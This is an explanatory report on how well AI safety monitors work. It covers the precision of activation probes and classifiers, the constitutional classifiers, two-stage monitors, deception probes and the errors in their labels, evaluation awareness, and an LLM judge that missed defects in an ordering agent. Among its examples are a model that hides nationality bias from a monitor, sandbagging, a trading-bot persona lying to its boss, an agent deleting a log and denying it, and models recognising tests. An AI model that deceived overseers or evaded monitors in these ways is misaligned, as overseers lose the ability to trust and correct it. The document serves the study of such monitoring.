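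| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The probes look fairly similar on short prompts. On long ones, the averaging probe missed nearly every attack, and the attention probe missed 88%. The paper attributes the attention probe's weakness in one passage to false alarms on long prompts, but the probe raised none in the reported results. The highest-score probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. A 1.9-in-a-million chance of a false alarm at each token, independent of the other tokens, would be enough to flag 82% of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

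The rolling-window attention probe performed well on long prompts even though it was trained on none. It takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and returns the highest. An automated search with AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs with a language model, produced another probe that did about as well. Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling-window probe for further work, though they found no significant difference between the best designs.

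Other changes in traffic remained a problem. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. In harmless multi-turn conversations about security, the rolling-window probe raised false alarms on 11.5%, Flash on 19.7%, and a linear probe with a moving average on 75%. All the rates on those conversations are multiples of 1/61, so the test probably included only 61 of them and the figures are rough.

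At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the rolling-window probe's error rates on short prompts imply a precision of about 1.3%. This estimate is generous because it assumes that none of the harmless traffic is a hard negative. The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many. With the original weight, the rolling-window probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%, so this stricter setting would raise precision only to just under 4%.

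The researchers got better results by combining the probe with a language model. They set two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and the language model decides the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The main text says that about 8% of prompts went to Flash, but an appendix says about 3%, which is more consistent with that saving. The error bars overlap widely, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain. The saving is much clearer, because the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model.

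### Refusals under Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers block a reply when they detect content about such weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a list of rules about what is allowed.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an early version of their classifiers on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. Anthropic said at the time that the increase was not statistically significant.

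The version that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 uses a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its first stage. When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, also scores the exchange. The system then adds the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Anthropic ran it for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026, as a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without acting on the result. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ended in a flag.

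Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. That comparison is shaky. The older figure is a rise in refusals per conversation on a small sample, and the newer one is a share of queries. Cunningham and colleagues also reported refusal rates on live traffic for their own rebuilt version of the old system and for two intermediate designs:

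| System | Model it guarded | Queries refused | Computing cost relative to old system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Single classifier reading both sides | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in stages | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final design refused about a third less often than the rebuilt old design, but more often than both intermediate designs. The models and periods differ, so some of the variation may come from the traffic. The reduction in the amount of computing needed is far larger and harder to attribute to such differences.

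The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, although Anthropic's post calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries". Nobody labelled the flagged queries as harmful or harmless, so the figure includes correct refusals. Like OpenAI's count of alerts, it still puts an upper limit on the false-positive rate. The system flags 500 of every million queries. If 100 of the million were real attempts, between 400 and 500 of the flags would be false, depending on how many attempts the system caught, and the false-positive rate would be between 0.04% and 0.05%. The refusal rate is therefore a good estimate of the false-positive rate as long as real attempts are this rare.

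The same figure gives much less information about precision, which could be anywhere from 0 to 20% in this example. If 1 query in 1,000 were a real attempt instead, all 500 flags could be correct, and the system would still have missed half the attempts. A refusal rate also doesn't show how many attempts get through. Anthropic estimates that from deliberate attacks. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious way around it.

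A refusal rate applies only to the traffic it came from. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for the old design and the single classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. On Anthropic's live traffic, the same thresholds gave refusal rates of 0.073% for the old design and 0.038% for the single classifier. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even with all of them set to 0.1% on WildChat.

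Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, to leave a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, a model it launched in 2026. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The questions are presumably harmless, since they come from an exam, but many cover the sciences that the classifiers monitor. Fortune (2026) reports an Anthropic estimate that a separate restriction on Fable 5, covering the development of advanced AI, would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That estimate covers all affected requests, without separating out those the restriction should have left alone.

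### A hundred monitors, or one monitor a hundred times

A company that guards against many kinds of misuse may run an *array* of monitors, several monitors over the same traffic whose alarms it combines. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if any one monitor does. If there are k monitors, each with a false-positive rate f, and their errors are independent, a harmless case gets past all of them with probability (1 − f)^k. The array's false-positive rate is therefore

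1 − (1 − f)^k

If 100 monitors each have a false-positive rate of 0.1% and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags a harmless case is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the combined precision of the monitors would be about 0.1%, even if they caught every true case. A single monitor with the same 0.1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 9% if it caught every true case.

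This rule produces fewer false alarms when the monitors make the same mistakes. The array's false alarm rate would stay at 0.1% if all 100 monitors flagged the same harmless cases, and would rise to 10% if no two flagged the same one. Independent monitors would come close to that maximum. But monitors that share their false alarms probably share their correct ones too, so adding more of them may not catch many more real cases.

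The company could hold the combined false alarm rate to 0.1% by cutting each monitor's rate to about 0.001%, though each monitor would then miss more true cases. It could instead leave each monitor's rate unchanged and flag a case only when several monitors agree. If their errors are independent, requiring two of the 100 monitors to agree would flag 0.46% of harmless cases, and requiring three would flag 0.015%. This only makes sense when the monitors look for the same behaviour. If one looks for bomb-making and another for malware, a true case will usually set off just one of them.

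The formula also applies to a single monitor that checks one conversation k times, so its rate per session can be far higher than its rate per query. Tech Jacks Solutions reports an early Anthropic figure, which nobody had independently verified, that Fable 5's classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. If a session had 20 queries and the alarms were independent, a rate of about 0.26% per query would give 5% per session.

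*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* counts false alarms over whole sequences. The method takes a calibration set of sequences with trusted labels and picks the most sensitive threshold that keeps the share of safe sequences flagged, plus a small correction for sample size, at or below a chosen target. With n safe sequences, the correction adds 1/(n + 1) to the estimated rate, so a target of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 safe sequences, and with that minimum, none may trigger the monitor.

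In the paper's experiments on maths problems and harmful conversations, this simple method kept the false alarm rate within the target, but the targets were 5% or more. The share of unsafe sequences it caught depended on the underlying score. It caught nearly all of them in a dataset that the scoring model was specially trained for, and under 80% in another where the researchers used a general-purpose safety classifier.

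The guarantee also requires the calibration data to resemble live traffic, because the false-positive rate at a given threshold can vary with the type of prompt. For Gemini's highest-score probe, the same threshold gave a false-positive rate of 1.1% on short prompts and 82% on long ones.

### Two stages and the errors they share

In a two-stage system, the second monitor checks only what the first one flags, and the system raises an alarm only if the second flags it too. The system can therefore tolerate many more false alarms from the first monitor, because each one leads to another check rather than a refusal.

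In a hypothetical set of a million conversations, the prevalence of 1 in 10,000 used earlier gives 100 true cases. The first stage catches 95% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, so it passes on 95 true cases and 9,999 false alarms. The second stage catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the first stage's, 85.5 true cases and about 500 false alarms remain on average. Together, the two stages have a sensitivity of 85.5% and a precision of about 15% (85.5 out of 585.5).

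That is a large improvement on the first stage alone, which has a precision of just under 1%. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 840 hours to review the first stage's alarms and 49 hours to review the second's.

Independence is the weak point. The second stage doesn't read a random sample of harmless conversations. It reads the 9,999 that looked harmful to the first stage, and many of those will be hard negatives that look harmful to almost any monitor. If the second stage still catches 85.5 of the true cases, its precision depends on how often it repeats the first stage's false alarms:

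| Share of the first stage's false alarms that the second stage repeats | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 500 | 14.6% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 4.1% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.8% |

All four rows are compatible with a second stage that flags 5% of harmless conversations overall, so a developer who measured only that rate couldn't tell them apart. The developer would have to measure how often the second stage flags harmless conversations that the first stage has already flagged.

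Unlike shared false alarms, shared misses help slightly. If the five true cases that the first stage misses are all among the ten that the second would have missed anyway, the system catches 90 cases, compared with 85.5 if the misses are independent. If the two stages never miss the same case, it catches 85. A developer should therefore look for a second stage that makes different false alarms from the first.

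Hard negatives can make two monitors' errors correlated even if the monitors have nothing else in common. If 1% of harmless prompts are hard negatives, Gemini's rolling-window probe would flag 0.76% of harmless prompts overall and Gemini 2.5 Flash would flag 0.44%, given their error rates on each kind of prompt. Both monitors are much worse on hard negatives, so even if their errors are independent within each kind of prompt, they would both flag about 115 harmless prompts in a million. That is roughly three and a half times the 33 in a million found by multiplying their overall rates.

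Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores of a probe and two text classifiers on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku-based classifier's than the other text classifier's were. Pairing the Haiku-based classifier with the probe also let fewer attacks through than pairing it with the other text classifier. This is good evidence that the probe and the Haiku-based classifier miss different attacks. It doesn't show that they raise different false alarms, because the correlations were measured on attacks, not harmless traffic.

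### When a mostly false alarm is worth acting on

A precision of 15% may still sound like failure, since five of every six alarms are false. Whether the monitor is useful depends on what happens after an alarm. Let B be the benefit of acting on a true alarm and C the cost of acting on a false one. If precision is p, acting on an alarm gains pB − (1 − p)C on average, which is positive when

p > C / (B + C)

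With the two-stage system above, acting on an alarm is worthwhile if the benefit from a true alarm is at least 5.8 times the loss from a false one. With the single monitor, whose precision is just under 1%, the benefit must be about 101 times the loss. That ratio is plausible if a false alarm takes someone five minutes to check and a true one stops a serious attack.

Kramár and colleagues chose weights that imply a ratio of this kind. They counted a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts as ten times as bad as a percentage point of missed attacks. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, there are 9,999 harmless prompts for each attack, so these weights make one missed attack about as bad as 1,000 false alarms. The break-even precision would then be about 0.1%, well below the rolling-window probe's 1.3%. At a different prevalence, the same weights would imply a different ratio.

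The cost C of a false alarm depends on how the developer responds to it, so a developer can make a monitor worth using without improving the monitor itself. A false alarm does very little harm if it only sends the conversation to a second model, more if the user is refused an answer, and more still if the user's account is closed. Anthropic limits the harm from Fable 5's false alarms by sending flagged requests to Opus 5, a capable model with less knowledge of biology that could help an attacker, so a user with a harmless question usually still gets an answer.

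Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, measured both sides of this trade-off in an experiment on mathematics. He took partial solutions by four small language models and, after one step in each, inserted a note giving the model's confidence as 10%. After a wrong step, the note made the model more likely to reach the right answer. After a correct step, it sometimes led the model to abandon sound reasoning. He compared both effects with those of a note giving 95% confidence, and calculated how precise a monitor would have to be for the low-confidence note to help overall.

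| Model | Break-even precision, ordinary instructions | Break-even precision, told to recheck when confidence is low |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 44.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3% | 81.4% |

With instructions to recheck, the note raised Mistral's success after a wrong step by only 2.5 percentage points and lowered it after a correct step by 11, so more than four in five alarms would have to be true for the note to help overall. Phi-4's success rose by 35 points after a wrong step and fell by about 9 after a correct one, but this result is weak because it comes from only 25 problems and the fall was not statistically significant. Using a 95% confidence note as the comparison also makes some of the results look better than they are. Llama recovered from 20.8% of errors with the low-confidence note and 10.6% with the high-confidence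 one, but it recovered from 13.4% when Theron left Llama's own stated confidence in place, which is closer to what would happen without a monitor.

None of this concerns safety, and the percentages won't carry over to misuse or deception, but the dependence on the model will. The same response to the same alarm can need a precision of 20% with one model and 80% with another. The break-even figures also don't account for repeated checks. Theron calculates that with a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, only 77.4% of solutions with an error at the sixth step would reach that step without a false alarm.

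When people review the alarms, B and C may change with the number of false alarms. Axelsson expected reviewers to stop paying attention, but based this on studies of industrial operators. There seems to be little direct evidence about people who review alarms from AI monitors, and the Google and Anthropic experiments tested automated systems.

The effect could easily be large enough to matter. Suppose a true alarm does 20 times as much good as a false one does harm, so the break-even precision is 4.8%. A two-stage system with 15% precision is well above that. If tired reviewers dismissed half of the true alarms, the average benefit of a true alarm would roughly halve and the break-even precision would rise to about 9%. If they dismissed three-quarters, it would rise to about 17%, and the reviews would do more harm than good. A developer can check for this by planting known cases in the review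 queue and counting how many the reviewers recognise.

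## Probes for deception and the lack of confirmed examples

A developer can plant a request for malware in a review queue because anyone who reads it can see what it is. A lie is harder to plant because the same false sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on what the model believed and intended. Researchers have trained probes to detect deception from a model's activations, and some look very accurate in tests, but those results depend on whether the test cases were labelled correctly.

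### The Apollo Research probe

Apollo Research tests AI systems for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of developers or users. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained one probe on true statements, placing each statement once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The probe learned to tell the two sets of activations apart token by token, and its score for an answer is the average of its scores for the answer's tokens. They trained another probe on short role-play scenes in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive.

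The tests used situations unlike the training data. In one, the model plays a trading bot that can trade on an inside tip, after which its boss asks whether it had inside information. According to Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the AUROC in such tests ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, give the reported sensitivity as at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1 answer in 10,000 were deceptive, this would imply:

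precision = (0.0001 × 0.96) / (0.0001 × 0.96 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.0095

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be true.

The sensitivity figure is also doubtful. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the probe and could reproduce the published result only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The intended method is to average the token scores within each harmless answer, then choose the threshold that 1% of these averages exceed. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the answers and chose the threshold that 1% of them exceeded. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold using the averages, sensitivity was 73.2%.

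The correction lowered sensitivity, so it must have raised the threshold, which means the original threshold flagged more than 1% of harmless answers. This is probably because short answers have more variable averages but contribute few tokens to the pool. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the correction reduces precision only slightly, from 0.95% to 0.73%. The share of lies the probe misses rises much more, from 4 in every 100 to about 27.

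### Probes that detect the instruction instead of the lie

A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions can do well by detecting the instruction rather than the lie. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), using 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered factual questions as an ordinary assistant and again as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model normally says as an assistant.

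In this dataset, every true answer follows the assistant's prompt and every false one follows a character's prompt, so a probe could separate them perfectly by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers therefore ran a second test that put both answers after the character's prompt. In another test, they asked the model a simple sum and told it to answer in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer followed the instruction. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate the false answers as more truthful than the true ones.

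| What the probe was trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Wrong answer follows the formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenes (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
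| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on opposite instructions did worse than chance once the prompt no longer gave away the answer. The probe trained on paired answers to one prompt did well in that test but failed the formatting test almost completely, so it had also learned something other than truth. The new probe did best because its training data included cases where the model was told to give the wrong answer. Its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising because von Klinski and colleagues designed the data to rule out that shortcut. They expect that other shortcuts remain.

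Jayabahu explains how such a mistake can go unnoticed. In his experiment, a prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true number and a rival the other one. He trained Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, with rewards until it lied to the rival in every test. He then fitted a probe on conversations with allies, using the secret number as the label. In those conversations the true number and the expected answer are always the same, so the labels can't determine which of the two the probe learns.

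On conversations with rivals, this probe had an average AUROC of 0.006, which means that it ranked nearly every pair of cases backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true number, and a researcher who concluded from the first probe that the model had learned to hide the truth would be wrong. The experiment shows that a developer whose only training data is conversations confirmed to be honest can't tell from them what the probe measures. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also stated the secret number, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe could recover something the model had to work out for itself.

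Monitors that read text can make similar mistakes. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. It caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when they came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise which model wrote the text.

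### Reflex, role-play and changed beliefs

Better training data would remove some of these shortcuts, but a researcher still needs to know which test cases are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody has enough cases known to be deceptive. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai also co-authored the Apollo probe paper. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. To apply that label, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

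Some misleading behaviour is closer to a reflex than to a plan. A stick insect fools birds without planning to, while a poker player bluffs because of what the other player will think. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its bias, or training may have given it a habit of writing harsher summaries for some applicants. A researcher couldn't tell which from the summaries alone, and would have to change what the model believes about the monitor and see whether its behaviour changes.

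Role-play also makes it unclear whether a model is trying to deceive. In the trading-bot test used for the Apollo probe, the model is given an elaborate persona as a bot called Alpha and a history of messages from colleagues. If the model then lies to its boss, it may be trying to deceive, or it may have taken the prompt as a request to play a dishonest trader. The very high AUROC therefore shows that the probe can separate these transcripts, but not whether it would detect a model that lies to its real developers.

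A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, which looks like a lie. But it kept claiming this even when they told it to stop role-playing, and stopped only when given convincing evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak. The effect was much weaker when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the original prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answer would have been honest but wrong.

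Researchers commonly label lies by asking a model a question in a neutral setting and again under pressure. If the answers conflict, they count the second as a lie. This method assumes that the model's belief stayed the same. Observers can often infer what people and animals believe from their actions because their goals are fairly clear. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, and a model that only chats takes no actions that might contradict its words.

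Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet show whether a deception probe works on strategic deception. That seems right for sensitivity, which by definition can only be measured on true cases. The lack of confirmed examples is less of an obstacle to estimating the false-positive rate. When deception is rare, the share of live traffic that a probe flags puts an upper limit on that rate without any labels, as with Anthropic's refusal rates.

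### How wrong labels distort error rates

Suppose that a share *a* of the cases labelled honest are really deceptive, and a share *b* of those labelled deceptive are really honest. If the probe scores mislabelled cases like others of their true kind, a test will measure:

false-positive rate = (1 − a) × true false-positive rate + a × true sensitivity

sensitivity = (1 − b) × true sensitivity + b × true false-positive rate

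If 100 of the 10,000 cases labelled honest in a test set are actually deceptive, a perfect probe will flag those 100 and none of the other 9,900. Each flag will count as a false alarm, so the measured false-positive rate will be 1%. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, that rate implies a precision of about 1%, although the probe's true precision is 100%.

To bring the measured rate down to 0.1%, a developer would have to raise the threshold until the probe flagged only 10 of the 100 hidden deceptive cases. If deceptive cases elsewhere have similar scores, the probe would then miss about 90% of them too. A developer can confirm that a highly sensitive probe has a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 only if well below 1 in 10,000 of the cases labelled honest are actually deceptive.

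The reverse error is to label honest answers "deceptive". If 30% of the answers labelled deceptive are honest, a perfect probe will correctly not flag them, and its measured sensitivity will be 70%. A developer would then wrongly believe that the probe misses 30% of lies.

Wrong labels can also make a bad probe look good, if the probe detects whatever the researcher used to assign the labels. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models using questions with an instruction to answer honestly or to lie. In 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie. Kumar compared these cases with cases where the model did lie in two of the models, and the AUROC was at least 0.998 for both kinds.

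If the probes had detected false statements and scored the correct answers like honest ones, the overall AUROC would have been between about 0.80 and 0.86. The much higher result means the probes detected something present whether or not the model lied. Kumar accepts that this could be an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out. The simpler explanation is that the probes detected the instruction, which fits the later results on role-play and formatting.

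Hand-checking reduces label errors but doesn't eliminate them. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples of models answering under pressure. They first labelled the answers by simple signals, such as whether a model changed its answer to agree with the user, then had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each case. About a quarter of the labels changed. If all those changes were corrections and affected both classes equally, a perfect detector scored against the original labels would have appeared to miss about 25% of lies and flag about 25% of honest answers. In random samples, GPT-5's labels often matched the researchers' own readings better than the original labels did, but the researchers say they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

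### Attempts to get better labels

One way around the problem is to detect statements the model believes to be false, which are much easier to produce because they don't require an intent to mislead. But the researcher still has to establish what the model believes, and Smith and colleagues point out that reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs cause the same trouble here. The study of flat-earthers and medieval physicians labels every answer according to what the ordinary assistant believes, even when the model is playing a role. That gives clear labels, but a probe that met this definition perfectly would also flag an unreliable narrator the model wrote for a novelist. On live traffic, harmless fiction would be a large source of false alarms.

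A falsehood detector can also miss deception by omission. Smith and colleagues suggest that such a detector could catch every case of strategic deception, since deception requires the ability to state falsehoods knowingly, but Hopkins and colleagues note that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. For example, an agent could leave a failed test out of its report.

Labels can also come from the model's written reasoning. If the model states a plan to mislead the user in its chain of thought, the label is hard to dispute. Smith and colleagues accept this method as sound for current models, but it labels deception without written reasoning as honest. Suppose a test set contains 100 strategic lies and the model writes down its plan in 60 of them. A probe that detects only those 60 will have a measured sensitivity of 100% but a true sensitivity of 60%, because the test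 labels the other 40 lies as honest. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is less monitorable, so error rates measured on one model may not hold for the next.

Researchers can also train models to deceive, which gives them more control over what the model hides. Smith and colleagues were initially hopeful about this approach but came to doubt it, because ordinary training changes what a model says but may not change what it believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still believe it is blue, might have come to believe it is green, or might have learned to say so automatically. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and, for most of them, found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

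Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own. Some act on a hidden belief about the user's gender but deny having it, and others deliberately do badly at mathematics when asked in English. They kept only training examples in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief carried over to new tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The better of their two base models used the trained gender in 78% of such cases. An earlier model of this kind, trained to treat its user as female, had assumed a male user 23% of the time.

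The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, was 0.85 when Cooney and colleagues prompted the base models to lie, but it fell to 0.52 on these models, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so its scores still carried some information but the threshold was in the wrong place. Training may not be the cause, because the probe also did poorly when the researchers prompted a model to keep the gender secret. A probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" did better, at 0.65.

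An LLM judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected their training examples for reasoning that revealed the belief. Any method of confirming that a model is lying is itself a kind of lie detector, so confirmed examples will tend to be ones that some detector can already catch. This circularity is the best reason to doubt that trained models can fully replace natural examples.

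Cases from real use avoid that artificiality. An agent that deletes a log and then denies it has left evidence of what it knew. But Smith and colleagues expect such cases to be at least as hard to label, because researchers control less of the situation and must rule out more explanations. In 2025 they thought it quite possible that current models never deceive strategically in natural settings. Von Klinski's team cites a 2026 incident report from the UK AI Security Institute in which AI systems manipulated real people to advance their objectives. Even a well-documented incident is only one case, and estimating sensitivity requires many more.

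A probe trained on simple lies might still catch complicated ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that researchers need real examples to check it. The results so far are discouraging even for transfer between simple settings. Hopkins and colleagues trained language models, not probes, to detect their own lies. The AUROC was 0.95 on the types of lie used in training and between 0.70 and 0.75 on others. Kumar trained a probe for the largest Gemma 3 model on instructed lies. Its AUROC was 1.00 on other instructed lies and 0.15 on lies from MASK, a benchmark that gives models a reason to contradict what they believe.

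*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the system prompts used in training explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but those probes were chosen using the test results, so this figure overstates what a developer could achieve in advance.

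Varied training data clearly helps against the shortcuts that researchers have thought of. Kumar found that changes in style, such as asking the model to talk like a pirate, reduced a probe on the largest Gemma 3 model to chance. After he added four styles to the training data, its average AUROC on four other styles was 0.983. The new probe in the role-play study also transferred from simple facts about cities and chemical symbols to flat-earthers and medieval physicians with little loss. None of these tests included a model pursuing its own goals against its developers, so they don't show how much varied data would help there.

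### Signs that a model recognises a test

Researchers also try to measure another internal event, *evaluation awareness*, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters for every error rate above, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic document that describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model's responses so often stated that it was being tested.

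Heidari and colleagues compared the outputs of six open-weight models with what the models' activations suggest. They built a probe by averaging the difference in activations across 16 pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt described the model as talking to a real user and the other described it as talking to an AI evaluator. They then tested whether the probe could separate everyday user messages from MASK prompts. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in every model.

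To measure awareness in the written answers, they gave each model 1,000 MASK prompts, collected three answers to each, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer showed awareness of a test. All the prompts came from a test, so a model that always recognised and mentioned this would score 100%. The judge found some sign of awareness, mostly weak or ambiguous, in 0.17% to 6.1% of answers, depending on the model. It found explicit awareness or a change of strategy in only 0.07% to 0.20%, or two to six of each model's 3,000 answers. The judge was told to choose the lower category when unsure, so it may have missed some.

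There is only weak evidence that the gap reflects hidden awareness, with models recognising tests but not mentioning it. The labels record which dataset each prompt came from, and nobody knows in which cases a model recognised the test. MASK prompts also differ from everyday messages in subject and style, so a probe could separate them without detecting any recognition. Heidari and colleagues showed that a random direction in the activations didn't separate the prompts in the same way, but a direction that tracks style still might. An AUROC of 0.7 also doesn't measure how often a model recognised the test.

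The two measures also agree poorly on individual prompts. The correlation between the probe's score and the judge's never exceeded 0.19 in any model or layer, and for four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. But when the researchers pushed the models' activations towards the "evaluator" side, the judge's average score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes, but since it came from prompts about an AI evaluator, adding it may simply make the model write about that subject.

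Smith and colleagues asked several Google models directly whether they would be likely to encounter various MASK prompts in real use. The larger and newer models generally found most kinds of MASK prompt implausible, and when asked who would write them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher. The question itself may have prompted this suspicion, so these answers don't show that the model was suspicious while answering the original prompt.

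A model might lie in an easily detectable way when a deception probe is being tested and more carefully in real use. The test would then overestimate the probe's sensitivity, and nothing in the test data would reveal the error. Cooney and colleagues raise this possibility and say that, to their knowledge, nobody has studied it directly for lie detectors.

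## Correcting the rate reported by an automated judge

Mistakes in a coffee order are much easier to confirm than lies, so researchers can count how many an automated check misses. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. The automated check reported no failures in a batch of 100 conversations, but a person who read the same conversations confirmed 23 separate defects.

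A team that knows its judge's error rates can try to correct the rate the judge reports, using a formula epidemiologists have had since 1978. The formula works well when the outcome is common and the error rates are accurate, but when the behaviour is rare, a tiny mistake in the assumed specificity can greatly change the corrected rate.

### The ordering agent and its two automated checks

Zhang and colleagues tested a shopping agent for a coffee brand in Singapore, in English and Mandarin. The agent manages a cart, answers questions about products and should place an order only after the customer confirms it. It was in production, but a program generated the test conversations, each with five to nine customer messages.

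An LLM judge gave every conversation a pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate verdict, the *gate*, determined whether the conversation counted as a failure. A conversation failed the gate only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, regardless of the judge's scores and notes.

The judge wrote bug notes on 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate failed none of the conversations, so the reported zero came from the gate. By a keyword count, 114 of the notes described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. The judge had no category for these problems and labelled 113 of them brand-voice faults.

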